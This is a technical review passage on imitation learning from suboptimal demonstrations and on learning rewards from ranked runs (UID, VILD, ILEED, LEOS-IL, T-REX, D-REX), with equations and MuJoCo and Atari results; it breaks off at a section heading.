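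Wang, Du and Xu found the same pattern in their later paper. WGAIL did best on Ant when half of the demonstrations were optimal, but was no better than GAIL once the share fell below a quarter. Behavioural cloning weighted by the policy's own action probabilities began to do worse than ordinary cloning at about the same share. *A Survey of Imitation Learning* (2023) notes that such reweighted cloning converges to the optimal policy only when optimal demonstrations are the majority.

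Wang, Du and Xu's own method, UID, avoids estimating weights. It treats the demonstrations as an unlabelled mixture, in which a fraction c resembles what the learner currently does:

p(x) = c p_θ(x) + (1 − c) p_rest(x)

The discriminator has to tell the learner's behaviour from the remainder, p_rest. There are no separate samples of the remainder, so UID estimates the remainder's average loss by subtracting c times the learner's average from the pool's average. The technique comes from positive-unlabelled learning, which trains a classifier on examples of one known class and an unlabelled mixture. Here the known class is the learner's behaviour.

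Early in training the learner performs poorly, so the demonstrations that resemble its behavior are mostly poor and the rest are mostly good. The learner therefore imitates the good ones first. But Wang, Du and Xu prove that the objective reaches its optimum only when the learner's occupancy measure equals that of the whole pool, including the poor demonstrations. UID changes the order in which the learner copies the demonstrations but not the final target, so any lasting benefit depends on training not reaching the optimum.

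UID improved every adversarial method it was added to. When a quarter of the Ant demonstrations were optimal, it raised the true return of two such methods from 1,348 to 1,709 and from 1,179 to 1,674. Setting c to 0.7 worked best in most cases, regardless of the true share of optimal data.

### Assuming a form of error

Datasets collected from several people usually record who gave each demonstration. VILD and ILEED combine this information with an assumption about how people err.

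Tangkaratt, Han and colleagues (2019), in *VILD*, assume that every demonstrator intends the optimal action a but executes a noisy version u. The noise is Gaussian, and its covariance C_k is specific to demonstrator k. They build this into maximum entropy IRL, so that the reward scores the intended action and the noise accounts for the rest. The factor for each step is

∫ exp(r(s, a)) N(u; a, C_k) da

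where N(u; a, C_k) is the Gaussian density of executing u when intending a. This integral is intractable in large action spaces, so VILD trains a network to guess the intended action from the executed one. The guess trades reward against squared distance from u, scaled by the covariance. For a steady demonstrator it stays close to what the person did, and for an erratic one it moves towards whatever the current reward favours.

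This comes close to the original aim of inverse optimal control, because the learned reward describes what the demonstrators were trying to do. Tangkaratt and colleagues tested VILD with ten demonstrators, each made by adding a different amount of noise to an optimal policy. VILD reached a true return of 4,559 on HalfCheetah and 3,719 on Ant, while standard maximum entropy IRL reached 1,192 and 731. When the noise varied over time and with the size of the action, as in human movement, VILD's returns fell only to 4,394 and 3,396.

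Much of this gain came from an added step that samples steadier demonstrators more often when updating the reward. Without it, VILD scored 1,848 on HalfCheetah and 1,426 on Ant, where unweighted AIRL scored 1,417. Tangkaratt and colleagues introduced the step to speed up learning, but in these tests it acted much like filtering out the less steady demonstrators.

*Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (Beliaev, Shih and colleagues, 2022) lets a demonstrator's skill vary by state. Its method, ILEED, learns a vector for each state, describing the skills it requires, and a vector for each demonstrator, describing the skills they have. The inner product of the two, mapped to between 0 and 1, is the demonstrator's expertise in that state. In continuous control, ILEED models a less expert demonstrator's actions as having the same centre as the optimal policy's but a wider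 spread. It fits the policy and the vectors together by maximum likelihood. Because expertise depends on the state, the learned policy can combine one demonstrator's good start with another's good finish.

ILEED learns a policy but does not recover a reward. When every expertise level is fixed at 1, it reduces to behavioural cloning. Beliaev and colleagues tested it on robot-arm data from human demonstrators, grid worlds and chess. It beat competing methods in 21 of 23 settings, by 7% on average and by up to 60%.

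Maximum likelihood does not always identify the optimal policy in this model. The true action distribution may look like a low-expertise version of some other distribution, and the fit can then converge to that other distribution, with expertise estimates that are too low for every demonstrator. Beliaev and colleagues prove that this cannot happen if the state vectors are known and sufficiently interdependent, all demonstrators visit all states, and the demonstrators' expertise levels avoid certain coincidences. More demonstrators make such coincidences less likely.

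The guarantee also requires errors to scatter around the right action, which they don't when a demonstrator has a bad habit. Suppose the correct torque for one joint in one state is 1. Demonstrator A habitually applies a torque that averages 0, with a standard deviation of 0.1. Demonstrator B averages 1, with a standard deviation of 0.5. If both supply the same amount of data, fitting one shared centre and two separate spreads puts the centre at about 0.01 and B's standard deviation at about 1.1. The fit therefore treats A's habit as the optimal action and B as the novice. B would need to supply nearly three times as much data as A to reverse this.

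### Demonstrator identity as a label

Pan and colleagues also use the identity of the demonstrators, but they do not assume random errors. Their method, LEOS-IL, supposes that all demonstrators draw on the same two sources, the optimal policy and one suboptimal policy of any form, in different proportions. Demonstrator i's expertise α_i is the share of their state-action pairs that come from the optimal policy:

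ρ_i(x) = α_i p_opt(x) + (1 − α_i) p_sub(x)

The α_i and the optimal pairs are unknown, but the data identify the demonstrator who supplied each pair. A classifier can learn to predict the demonstrator from a pair, and its predictions carry information about the pair's quality. Suppose that two demonstrators supply equal amounts of data, with expertise 0.9 and 0.1. An optimal pair then came from the first demonstrator with probability 0.9, and a suboptimal one with probability 0.1. The higher the predicted probability that a pair came from the first demonstrator, the more likely the pair is to be optimal.

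Bayes' rule makes this exact. Let f be a pair's confidence score, which Pan and colleagues call its optimality score, and let q_i be demonstrator i's share of the data. The probability that demonstrator i produced the pair is

T_i(f) = q_i [(α_i − α′) f + α′(1 − α_i)] / Σ_j q_j [(α_j − α′) f + α′(1 − α_j)]

where α′ is the share of optimal pairs expected where the score will be used, which Pan and colleagues fix at 0.5. In the example, T_1 = 0.1 + 0.8f, so a pair that points to the first demonstrator with probability 0.7 has a score of 0.75. The network outputs f, a final layer converts it with T, and training compares the result with the true identity. Removing the final layer afterwards leaves the score. If all demonstrators have the same expertise, T no longer depends on f and the method cannot learn anything about quality.

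Because T requires the unknown α_i, LEOS-IL alternates between two estimates:

1. Start with random expertise levels between 0.1 and 0.9.
2. Train the score, using T with the current levels.
3. Set each α_i to the fraction of demonstrator i's pairs with a score above 0.5.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3.

This procedure trains on its own estimates, and it sometimes gives everyone nearly the same level. Pan and colleagues restart it from new random values when the variance of the levels is below 0.0005. They also assume that the data contain some pairs that are certainly optimal and some that are certainly not, because otherwise the levels would not be uniquely determined.

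The identities hold equally well if every f is replaced with 1 − f and every α_i with 1 − α_i, so the procedure separates the pairs into two groups without establishing which is good. Pan and colleagues ask an expert to check the predicted labels of five pairs and reverse all the labels if most are wrong. On Ant, a single query did nearly as well as five. One comparison was similarly enough for CAIL on Reacher. In both cases, the added input indicates which behaviour is better, which cannot be determined from the behaviour alone.

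### Refining the score during training

LEOS-IL then trains a policy by reinforcement learning with the reward −log(1 − f). The score has so far been trained only on demonstrations, but the learner soon reaches states that no demonstrator visited, so Pan and colleagues keep updating the score as the policy trains. In addition to the identity loss, they penalise high scores on the learner's own behaviour and train on blends of learner pairs and apparently optimal demonstrated pairs, with target scores in proportion to the blend. In each round, they reselect the apparently optimal pairs by taking the highest-scoring fraction k of the demonstrations.

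As the learner improves, the penalty term begins to penalise good behaviour, much as a GAIL discriminator does. To prevent this, Pan and colleagues stop reselecting the optimal pairs once the selection stabilises. Without this precaution, the return on Ant fell from about 6,080 to 2,130 in the easier of their two tests. The final reward thus depends on the course of the learner's training. Pan and colleagues state that they aim to learn robust policies, not to recover the reward.

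Their theorem on recovering the optimal policy has several conditions. The score must be exact and below 1 on the relevant pairs, and every policy available to the learner must stay within the demonstrated state-action pairs. With r for the reward and ρ for occupancy measures, each such policy π must also satisfy

Σ ρ_π(x)² r(x) / ρ_opt(x) ≤ Σ ρ_opt(x) r(x)

where both sums run over the pairs that the optimal policy visits. This rules out the gains from concentration described earlier. Rearranged, it requires the optimal policy to out-earn π by at least half of Σ (ρ_π − ρ_opt)² r / ρ_opt. The condition therefore already contains the conclusion that no other policy earns more, and nobody can check it without knowing the optimal policy. It also conflicts with the assumption that some pairs are certainly optimal, because those pairs have a score of 1 and an infinite reward.

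### Results with varied and with uniformly low expertise

Pan and colleagues built six demonstrators for each of four MuJoCo tasks by mixing data from a fully trained policy and an early checkpoint. Each demonstrator provided 5,000 state-action pairs. In the first test, the demonstrators' expertise ranged from 0.1 to 0.9 in equal steps. In the second, it ranged from 0.05 to 0.15, so nine-tenths of the data were suboptimal. The baselines included robust imitation learning (RIL), which assumes that most of the data are optimal. The last column shows the reference with perfect labels.

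| Task and expertise | Cloning | ILEED | RIL | GAIL | WGAIL | LEOS-IL | GAIL, optimal pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, 0.1–0.9 | 1,342 | 1,428 | 102 | 1,387 | 1,744 | 6,085 | 5,660 |
| HalfCheetah, 0.1–0.9 | 2,318 | 1,526 | 1,632 | 3,036 | 4,336 | 8,751 | 9,278 |
| Swimmer, 0.1–0.9 | 21 | 17 | 29 | 77 | 116 | 305 | 294 |
| Walker2d, 0.1–0.9 | 308 | 440 | 1,187 | 949 | 665 | 3,959 | 3,703 |
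| Ant, 0.05–0.15 | 1,473 | 1,377 | 2 | 1,440 | 972 | 5,932 | 5,542 |
| HalfCheetah, 0.05–0.15 | 3,754 | 3,768 | 964 | 3,163 | 3,976 | 7,335 | 9,194 |
| Swimmer, 0.05–0.15 | 28 | 34 | 45 | 37 | 49 | 195 | 244 |
| Walker2d, 0.05–0.15 | 437 | 605 | 1,140 | 738 | 704 | 2,962 | 3,533 |

LEOS-IL beat every baseline that lacked perfect labels on every task, usually by a factor of two or more. In the second test, the other methods mostly ended near or below the early checkpoint's own return on Ant (1,266) and HalfCheetah (4,030), which suggests that they had copied that checkpoint. In the first test, LEOS-IL reached 90% of the fully trained policy's return on Ant but only 55% on HalfCheetah.

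The second test is harder because the demonstrators are more alike, so knowing which one produced a pair helps less in judging whether the pair is optimal. With just two demonstrators, at expertise levels of 0.05 and 0.15, the probability that a pair came from the better one is 0.75 if the pair is optimal and 0.47 if it is suboptimal. In the earlier example, these probabilities were 0.9 and 0.1. In the first test, the average error in the estimated expertise was below 0.004. In the second, LEOS-IL ranked the demonstrators correctly but overestimated the expertise of all of them. On Ant, it estimated levels of 0.15 to 0.25, and only about half of the pairs it labelled optimal were optimal.

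Refinement during training raised that precision to 98%, helped by the fact that Pan and colleagues set k to the true share of optimal pairs, so the refined selection contained exactly the right number. Someone with real data would have to guess k, and an overestimate hurts performance. In the second test on Ant, where the true share was 0.1, k = 0.05 gave a return of 5,888 and k = 0.2 gave 1,757.

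These demonstrators also fit the model by construction, since all six mixed the same two policies. ILEED did poorly partly because it assumes scattered errors, whereas an early checkpoint makes systematic ones. The tests included no human demonstrators, so they do not show which model of error better matches how people perform.

### When demonstrators share a mistake

A mistake that most demonstrators repeat can look like skill because it is common and consistent. Whether a method can reject it depends on what the method treats as evidence of good behaviour.

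| Method | Sign of good behaviour | When it can reject a mistake that dominates the data |
|---|---|---|
| CAIL | Leads to a reward that reproduces a given ranking | If the ranked runs differ in how much of the mistake they contain |
| WGAIL | Common among the demonstrators | Only if the mistake takes many different forms |
| UID | Unlike the learner's current behaviour | Early in training, if an untrained learner makes the mistake too |
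| VILD, ILEED | Close to the centre of the demonstrators' actions | If those who avoid the mistake are much steadier |
| LEOS-IL | More frequent among some demonstrators, with an expert to say which group of pairs is good | If demonstrators make the mistake at different rates |

CAIL and LEOS-IL are the best options when most demonstrations are suboptimal. In the second LEOS-IL test, a single suboptimal policy supplied 90% of the data, and the method still separated that policy's data from the rest. It succeeded because it relies on how the mixture changes from one demonstrator to the next, much more than on how often the mistake occurs overall. CAIL uses a ranking to determine which demonstrations are better, so it also does not need most of them to be good.

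Wang, Dong and colleagues instead require a small set of demonstrations known to be optimal. They train a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise, on this set, then add noise to the poor demonstrations and use the model to clean them. The optimal set defines good behaviour, but the method treats flaws as small perturbations that added noise can smooth away, which does not describe large, consistent mistakes.

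None of these methods can detect a mistake that every demonstrator makes equally often. Suppose six people guide a robot arm and all swing it too wide. The wide swing appears in good and bad runs alike, so ranking the runs does not penalize it, and a classifier cannot use it to tell the six people apart. LEOS-IL gives such a movement a score of about 0.5, so the learner still receives a positive reward for it.

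Differences in style cause a separate problem for LEOS-IL. If three of the six people approach a cup from the left and three from the right, the direction of approach predicts identity better than skill does. The model can divide the data in only one way, and it may divide the pairs by direction. An expert who checks five pairs would then probably find some labels right and others wrong. Such mixed results should be a warning, but LEOS-IL uses the expert's answers only to decide whether to reverse the labels.

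## Learning a cost from ranked demonstrations

CAIL uses a ranking of a few runs to decide which demonstrations to imitate. Trajectory-ranked Reward Extrapolation (T-REX), by Brown and colleagues, instead fits a reward that puts the runs in the right order. It then trains a new policy by reinforcement learning to maximise that reward, without imitating any of the demonstrations. Someone has to supply the order, either by comparing runs in pairs or by scoring each one. T-REX does not need the demonstrator's actions, and it needs the simulator only for the reinforcement learning.

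### The ranking loss

A neural network r̂(s) gives each state a reward, and the predicted return Ĵ(τ) is the sum of these rewards along trajectory τ. When the ranking puts τ₂ above τ₁, the model's probability for that preference is

P = exp(Ĵ(τ₂)) / [exp(Ĵ(τ₁)) + exp(Ĵ(τ₂))]

The loss for the pair is −log P. This is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952.

Suppose the network predicts a return of 3 for the worse run and 5 for the better one. Then P = 1 / (1 + exp(−2)) = 0.88, and the loss is 0.127. If the predictions were reversed, P would be 0.12 and the loss 2.127. The gradient of the loss with respect to the difference in returns has magnitude 1 − P, so it is about seven times as large for the reversed pair as for the correct one. A reward of zero everywhere explains any single demonstration perfectly, but a ranking rules it out because it gives P = 0.5 and a loss of 0.693 on every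 pair.

The loss does not fully determine the reward. If a reward orders every pair correctly, doubling it lowers the loss further, so its scale depends on when training stops. If the two trajectories in each pair are equally long, adding a constant to the reward of every state does not change the loss. Both the scale and the constant matter later, when the agent optimises the reward.

### Snippets and the ensemble

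Nine demonstrations give only 36 pairs, too few to train a large network. So T-REX cuts short snippets at random from two demonstrations and labels the snippet from the better demonstration as better. With demonstrations of 1,000 steps and snippets of 50, each pair of demonstrations yields about 900,000 possible snippet pairs. Brown and colleagues trained on 5,000 snippet pairs for each locomotion task.

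Some of these labels are wrong, because a snippet from a good run can be worse than one from a bad run. Snippets suit locomotion because a gait repeats, so 50 steps usually look like the whole run. Crowley, Serlin and colleagues (2025), in *SPLASH!*, point out that comparing snippets fails on long tasks with several stages, where two snippets may show different subtasks. They instead compare whole runs, using only some of the frames, and tested this on a capture-the-flag game between autonomous boats. Brown and colleagues had met the same problem on the Atari racing game Enduro, where a reward trained on snippets led to no points, so they switched to whole runs with fewer frames for that game.

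T-REX trains five networks on different random snippet pairs, divides each network's output by its standard deviation, and averages the results. For locomotion, Brown and colleagues then added the simulator's own control penalty, a hand-written term that penalizes large joint torques. The learned reward depends only on states, so it could not have represented this penalty. Brown and colleagues describe the penalty as a standard safety prior, and they checked that an agent trained on it alone does not move forward. But the simulator's true reward contains the same penalty, so they gave the learner part of the reward it was meant to infer. The ranking also doesn't determine how to weight the learned reward against the penalty, because it doesn't fix the learned reward's scale.

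### Why a ranking can point beyond the best run

The formula for P is the maximum entropy model with only two trajectories in the denominator. In maximum entropy IRL, the denominator Z covers every possible trajectory. Giving a high reward to fast running that nobody demonstrated makes the demonstrated runs less probable, so fitting the model lowers that reward. The ranking loss contains only the runs being compared, so it does not directly change the reward of an undemonstrated run.

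This is why the two methods assigned weights of opposite sign to the slow runner's speed. However, if the fastest demonstration ran at 1.5 m/s, a reward that rises up to that speed and then falls puts the demonstrations in the same order as one that keeps rising. Whether the learned reward keeps rising above 1.5 m/s therefore depends on how the network generalises.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, studied extrapolation in networks with ReLU units, the type that T-REX uses for locomotion. Outside the training data, the predictions almost immediately became linear along directions leading away from the origin, and a linear fit explained over 99% of their variation. The proof covers very wide two-layer networks trained with squared error, not a ranking loss, but the same behaviour appeared in experiments at other depths and widths. Linear extrapolation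 is correct only if the true function is also linear in that direction. The training data must also vary in enough directions for the network to learn the slope in each.

The locomotion benchmarks meet the first condition unusually well. Their true reward is mainly forward velocity, which is part of the state, so the correct extrapolation beyond the demonstrations is linear in velocity. In many other tasks, the correct extrapolation is not linear. For example, if demonstrators carry a full glass of water too slowly, the faster demonstrations rank higher, and a linear reward learned from those rankings keeps increasing past the speed at which the water spills.

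The second condition is harder to meet. As a partly trained runner improves, its posture, stride and speed tend to change together. If the demonstrations contain no fast run with a bad posture, the ranking does not determine which of these the reward should depend on, so the learned reward may depend on the wrong one.

A ranking also omits how much better one run is than another. Speeds of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 m/s give the same order as speeds of 0.5, 0.6 and 1.5 m/s. Li, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Distance-rank Aware Sequential Reward Learning for Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Demonstrations*, estimate these differences by assuming that the difference in return between two runs is proportional to the distance between the policies that produced them. This is reasonable for policies that differ only in their amount of noise, like the ones they used to make their rankings,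 but doubtful for two people who perform equally well in different styles. Even exact comparisons narrow the possible rewards without identifying a single one, because each comparison is a linear constraint on the reward, as Kim and colleagues note.

### Results on simulated bodies

Brown and colleagues used the partly trained agents introduced earlier as demonstrators. These had been trained with PPO, a standard algorithm. They ranked the agents' runs by true return and grouped them into overlapping stages, from the worst few runs to a larger set that included better ones. The baselines were GAIL and behavioural cloning from observation (BCO), which infers the demonstrator's missing actions and then clones them. The table gives the average distance travelled. Its last column shows T-REX with the runs ranked by when PPO produced them instead of by true return.

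| Task and stage | Runs | Best demonstration | T-REX | BCO | GAIL | T-REX, time order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah 1 | 9 | 12.5 | 46.9 | 7.7 | 7.4 | 51.4 |
| HalfCheetah 2 | 12 | 45.0 | 61.6 | 23.6 | 8.4 | 54.9 |
| HalfCheetah 3 | 24 | 89.9 | 143.4 | 57.1 | 26.3 | 154.7 |
| Hopper 1 | 9 | 3.7 | 15.1 | 3.5 | 8.1 | 10.7 |
| Hopper 2 | 12 | 5.4 | 10.1 | 4.4 | 11.0 | 11.4 |
| Hopper 3 | 18 | 8.0 | 15.8 | 4.6 | 12.6 | 11.2 |
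| Ant 1 | 12 | 1.6 | 4.9 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 5.6 |
| Ant 2 | 40 | 54.6 | 7.3 | 26.6 | 5.8 | 1.3 |

For comparison, PPO trained on the true reward reached 199 on HalfCheetah, 15.9 on Hopper and 182 on Ant.

HalfCheetah provides the clearest evidence of extrapolation. The T-REX agent travelled farther than the best demonstration at every stage, and nearly four times as far in the first, while both imitation methods fell short of the best demonstration. The quality of the demonstrations still limited how far the T-REX agent travelled. In the first stage, the demonstrators crawled and the agent learned to crawl faster, covering about a quarter of the distance that PPO covered when trained on the true reward. With better demonstrations in the third stage, it covered 72% of PPO's distance.

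On Hopper, T-REX nearly matched PPO on the true reward in two of the three stages. But GAIL also beat the best demonstration at every stage, and narrowly beat T-REX at the second, although nothing in GAIL indicates that faster is better. A likely explanation is that GAIL rewards the agent for staying up longer, and a hopper that stays up travels farther. GAIL's reward, −log D, is positive at every step, and a Hopper episode ends when the body falls. Beating the best demonstration on Hopper is therefore weak evidence that a method has inferred the demonstrator's aim.

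T-REX failed on Ant at the second stage. The best of its 40 demonstrations travelled 54.6 units, but its agent travelled only 7.3, far less than the cloned policy. Brown and colleagues found that the learned reward correlated less strongly with the true return on Ant than on the other two bodies, but they did not establish why. One possible cause is that Ant's true return also includes a bonus for staying upright and a penalty for torque. An agent early in training can raise its return by thrashing less, even if it goes nowhere, so the ranking may have largely reflected something other than distance. Another possible cause is that the ranking does not determine the additive constant in the learned reward. Ant episodes can end early, so if the learned reward is negative in most states, the agent can improve its return by ending the episode quickly.

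T-REX also did badly on Ant in the CAIL comparison, so good results on HalfCheetah do not guarantee good results on a body with more joints.

### How accurate the ranking must be

Brown and colleagues tested the effect of ranking errors on T-REX in the first Hopper stage by repeatedly swapping neighbouring runs in the ranked list. T-REX tolerated errors in up to about 15% of pairs, or roughly 5 of the 36, and its performance declined gradually beyond that.

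Random errors do limited damage because of the form of the loss. If 15% of the labels for one kind of pair are wrong, the loss is lowest at P = 0.85, which corresponds to a gap in predicted return of 1.73. The errors shrink the gap, but its sign stays correct until half the labels are wrong. Swapping neighbours is also a mild error, because it mostly confuses runs of similar quality. A consistent bias, such as the labeller's habit of marking down an unusual gait, can reverse pairs that are far apart in quality, and the network would then learn the bias.

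To see how accurately people rank, Brown and colleagues showed pairs of Atari game recordings to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. They collected six judgements for each ordered pair of videos, took the most common answer, and dropped pairs with a tie or a majority for "not sure". The remaining labels agreed with the true scores in 63% to 88% of pairs on seven of the eight games, and in 59% on Enduro. Brown and colleagues regard these figures as a worst case, because the workers had not played the games and some may have clicked at random.

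T-REX still outscored the best demonstration on five games, but label accuracy did not determine which five. It scored 2.6 times as much as the best demonstration on Beam Rider, where 37% of the labels were wrong, but less than the best demonstration on Pong, where 20% were wrong. The 15% figure from Hopper is therefore not a general threshold. In a separate Atari test, T-REX learned from recordings of novice human players, ranked by their true scores, and beat the best of them on three of five games. Neither test involved continuous control.

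### Rankings from the order of practice

The last column of the locomotion table gives results for which nobody ranked the demonstrations. Brown and colleagues instead assumed that a learner's later runs are better than its earlier ones, and the resulting rewards were about as good as those from the true ranking on most stages. Policies trained on these rewards beat the best demonstration at every stage of HalfCheetah and Hopper, but again failed to at Ant's second stage.

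The assumption suits PPO early in training, when performance rises fast. It suits people less well, because they reach plateaus, get tired and try worse techniques on the way to better ones. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study when it is possible to infer preferences from a learner. They consider learners whose average shortfall against the best policy approaches zero over time, and learners who converge to a slightly noisy version of the optimal policy. For each kind of learner, they prove guarantees for some inference methods or show that guarantees are impossible.

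Time order within a single run can also be a signal. *TimeRewarder* (Liu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) trains a network to predict how far apart two video frames are in time and which came first. The predicted distance from one frame to the next becomes the reward for that step. With 100 expert videos per task and an added signal for success, the learner reached nearly perfect success on nine of ten simulated robot-arm tasks.

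This removes the need for a ranking but again assumes good demonstrations, because a fumble in the video counts as progress like everything else. Repeated motion also causes problems. If a hand passes the same point with four steps left and again with one step left, a network given single frames predicts 2.5 both times. Including earlier frames in the input can fix this. A steady running gait is harder because it only repeats and has no end point.

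### Practice since 2025

T-REX collects its ranking once, before the new policy exists, so nobody checks the learned reward on the faster behaviour it produces. Many current methods instead ask for comparisons during training. *MAPL* (2026), on robot locomotion, describes a loop that periodically samples new runs from the current policy, ranks them and updates the reward. If the learned trend stops holding at some speed, a judge can point this out when the agent reaches that speed. This requires a person or an AI model to be available as judge throughout training. In Brown and colleagues' Atari experiments, T-REX needed at most 66 comparisons per game, while the earlier method they compared it with used 3,400 labels gathered during training.

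*TROFI* (Sestini, Bergdahl and colleagues, 2025) keeps the single ranking but trains the policy only on recorded data. It fits a T-REX reward to a fixed set of runs, uses it to label every recorded step, and then trains a policy without further access to the simulator. A penalty keeps the policy's actions near the recorded ones. On twelve datasets of Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d runs, scored so that a random policy gets 0 and an expert gets 100, its main results average 84.8, compared with 82.7 for the same algorithm trained on the true reward and 48.6 for behavioural cloning.

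The apparent lead over the true reward comes from how the results were selected. Sestini and colleagues ranked 5%, 10%, 50% or all of the runs, and their main results use whichever share did best on each dataset, a choice that requires the hidden reward. With any one share used throughout, the average is between 80.0 and 82.3, slightly below the average with the true reward. That is still a strong result, particularly since ranking only 5% of the runs takes almost no effort. However, the rankings came from the true returns, so the experiment does not test human judgement.

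*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) does test it, using ratings instead of comparisons. A person watches one run at a time and assigns it a class such as "bad", "neutral" or "good". One hundred ratings spread evenly over five classes imply 4,000 ordered pairs. Ratings can also show that two runs are both poor, which a comparison cannot.

R4 draws one run from each rating class, ranks these runs by predicted return with a smooth sorting function, and penalises the mean squared difference between rank and rating. If the ratings are 1, 2 and 0 and the predicted ranks are 0, 2 and 1, the loss is (1 + 0 + 1)/3 = 0.67. Unlike an earlier rating-based method, R4 does not push all runs in a class towards the same return.

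Eight participants each gave 100 ratings on Hopper, on Reacher, or on both. They used from 4 to 12 rating classes and often gave different ratings to runs with similar true returns. Policies trained on the R4 rewards still learned faster and reached higher true returns than those from the earlier method, and did only slightly worse than policies trained with simulated ratings. This is better evidence on human judgement in continuous control than the Atari rankings, though it comes from only eight people and two simple simulated robots. Kharyal and colleagues cite a review that found that fewer than half of the preference-based algorithms proposed between 2012 and 2024 had been tested on people other than their authors.

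People's judgements can also differ from the benchmark's reward for good reasons. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) reports a study with five volunteers in which, for some comparisons, most labellers preferred the segment with the lower true return because the other looked clumsy or indirect. The interface displayed each segment's true return as a tiebreaker, so the labels were not fully independent of the benchmark's reward. When a labeller's preferences differ from that reward in this way, a low true return does not show that the method learned the preferences incorrectly.

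Some reward networks now take earlier states into account. T-REX scores each state separately, so it cannot represent a preference that depends on what came before, such as a dislike of jerky motion when the current state does not reveal the jerkiness. *PrefMoE* (2026) still describes scoring each state-action pair separately as the most common approach, but the strongest methods it compares use transformers that read a whole segment. The comparison uses crowdsourced labels on HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d.

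In robot manipulation, researchers have begun to train one reward model for many tasks. In *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) fine-tune a pretrained vision-language model on over a million trajectories from 21 types of robot. The model learns to predict progress through each expert run and to pick the better of two runs. Most comparisons need no new human labels. For example, the training procedure pairs an expert run with a failed one, or plays part of an expert video backwards and marks it as worse.

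Comparisons helped the model order failed, mediocre and successful runs in unfamiliar scenes. The rank correlation with the correct order, where 1 is perfect, rose from 0.31 with progress labels alone to 0.54 with comparisons and 0.64 with failed runs added. On a real robot arm, reinforcement learning with this reward raised the success rate on one task from 20% to 85% in under 45 minutes, compared with 55% for the best competing reward model.

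Unlike T-REX, Robometer uses comparisons to teach its model to recognise bad behaviour, and it uses expert runs to define what counts as finished. Its progress score reaches its maximum of 1 at the end of an expert run, so a policy that finishes the task more gracefully than the expert gets no higher final score. This works for putting a marker in a pen holder, where experts are easy to find and success is clear, but it does not help with the slow runner, where every demonstration is poor and the task has no end point.

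## Creating rankings by adding noise to a cloned policy

T-REX fits a reward to ranked runs, so it needs demonstrations of differing quality and someone to rank them. A novice who has recorded one run, or ten equally poor ones, can supply neither. *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019) introduces Disturbance-based Reward Extrapolation (D-REX), which deliberately generates worse runs. D-REX trains a policy to copy the demonstrator, adds increasing amounts of random noise to the policy's actions, and ranks the resulting runs from least to most noise. The ranking relies on a general assumption that random behaviour is worse than the demonstrator's, instead of a person's judgement of each run.

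### The D-REX procedure

D-REX has five steps:

1. Train a clone of the demonstrator by behavioural cloning.
2. Choose a series of noise levels ε between 0 and 1. At each step of a run, the clone picks the action with probability 1 − ε. Otherwise the action is drawn uniformly from the allowed range.
3. Record several runs at each noise level.
4. For every two runs from different levels, label the one with less noise as better.
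5. Fit a reward to these labels with T-REX's ranking loss, and train a new policy on that reward.

For the MuJoCo tasks, Brown and colleagues used 20 evenly spaced noise levels starting at zero, with 5 runs at each, for 100 ranked runs. They discarded pairs of runs whose noise levels differed by less than 0.3, because these were most likely to be mislabeled. This left about 2,600 pairs, from which they cut snippets of up to 50 steps. The final reward averaged the outputs of three networks, each trained on 5,000 snippet pairs.

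Unlike T-REX, the procedure requires the demonstrator's actions as well as the states to train the clone, and it requires running the noisy clone in a simulator or on a real machine. Random torques may be acceptable on a simulated cheetah but not on a robot arm next to a person.

D-REX also relies on two assumptions: that the clone is clearly better than a random policy, and that its average performance falls as the noise increases. Brown and colleagues support the second with a simple count. If the clone picks the best action with probability β, and there are many possible actions, then the expected share of wrong actions is

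1 − β(1 − ε)

For β = 0.6, this share rises steadily from 40% without noise to 100% with full noise. The calculation assumes a finite set of actions, one best action in each state, and independence between the visited states. These assumptions don't hold for a robot's torques, where every action is slightly off and an early stumble affects everything after it. Better support comes from experiments in which Brown and colleagues cloned partly trained agents on Hopper, HalfCheetah and seven Atari games. The average true return fell almost steadily as noise increased, until it reached the level of random play.

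### Why worse behaviour can point to better behaviour

Suppose the clone of the slow runner averages 1 m/s, slows to 0.5 m/s with half of its actions replaced, and only twitches near the start line with all of them replaced. Speed falls as noise rises, so the ranking loss gives speed a positive weight, and an agent that maximises the learned reward will try to run faster than 1 m/s. More generally, Brown and colleagues say that a feature probably lowers the true reward if it becomes more common with noise, raises it if it becomes less common, and doesn't affect it if it stays the same.

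Some earlier versions of maximum entropy IRL also used random or perturbed runs, but to estimate the normalising constant Z. Brown and colleagues regard these versions as a special case of their approach, with a single noise level and a reward that is a weighted sum of known features.

D-REX's inference is sound if the demonstrator's behaviour falls somewhere between random and good. For example, a novice's movements are jerky, but random torques produce even jerkier ones, so the ranking penalises jerkiness even if nobody has demonstrated a smooth movement. D-REX can correct faults like this, which noise makes worse, but it cannot correct faults that noise removes.

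### Results on Hopper and HalfCheetah

The demonstrators were again partly trained agents. The table gives average true returns, and each learned policy's figure is the best of three training runs.

| Task | Average demonstration | Best demonstration | Clone | GAIL | D-REX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,029 | 1,168 | 944 | 2,700 | 2,072 |
| HalfCheetah | 188 | 188 | −116 | 85 | 973 |

On HalfCheetah, D-REX scored about five times as much as the demonstration, while both imitation methods scored below it. The cloned policy had a negative return, so a ranking built from a very poor policy was still informative. But the demonstrator was also very poor, with a return of 973, well below the 3,467 that Wu and colleagues' "optimal" policy scored on HalfCheetah.

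On Hopper, D-REX beat the best demonstration by 77%, but GAIL, which uses no ranking, beat that demonstration by 131%. As with T-REX, a learner can raise its return on Hopper merely by staying up longer. D-REX's return also varied widely between trials, with a standard deviation of 1,574. To check whether D-REX had learned more than a survival bonus, Brown and colleagues trained agents that received one point for every step. D-REX beat those agents on six of seven Atari games, but the check did not include Hopper.

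### The spacing of the noise levels

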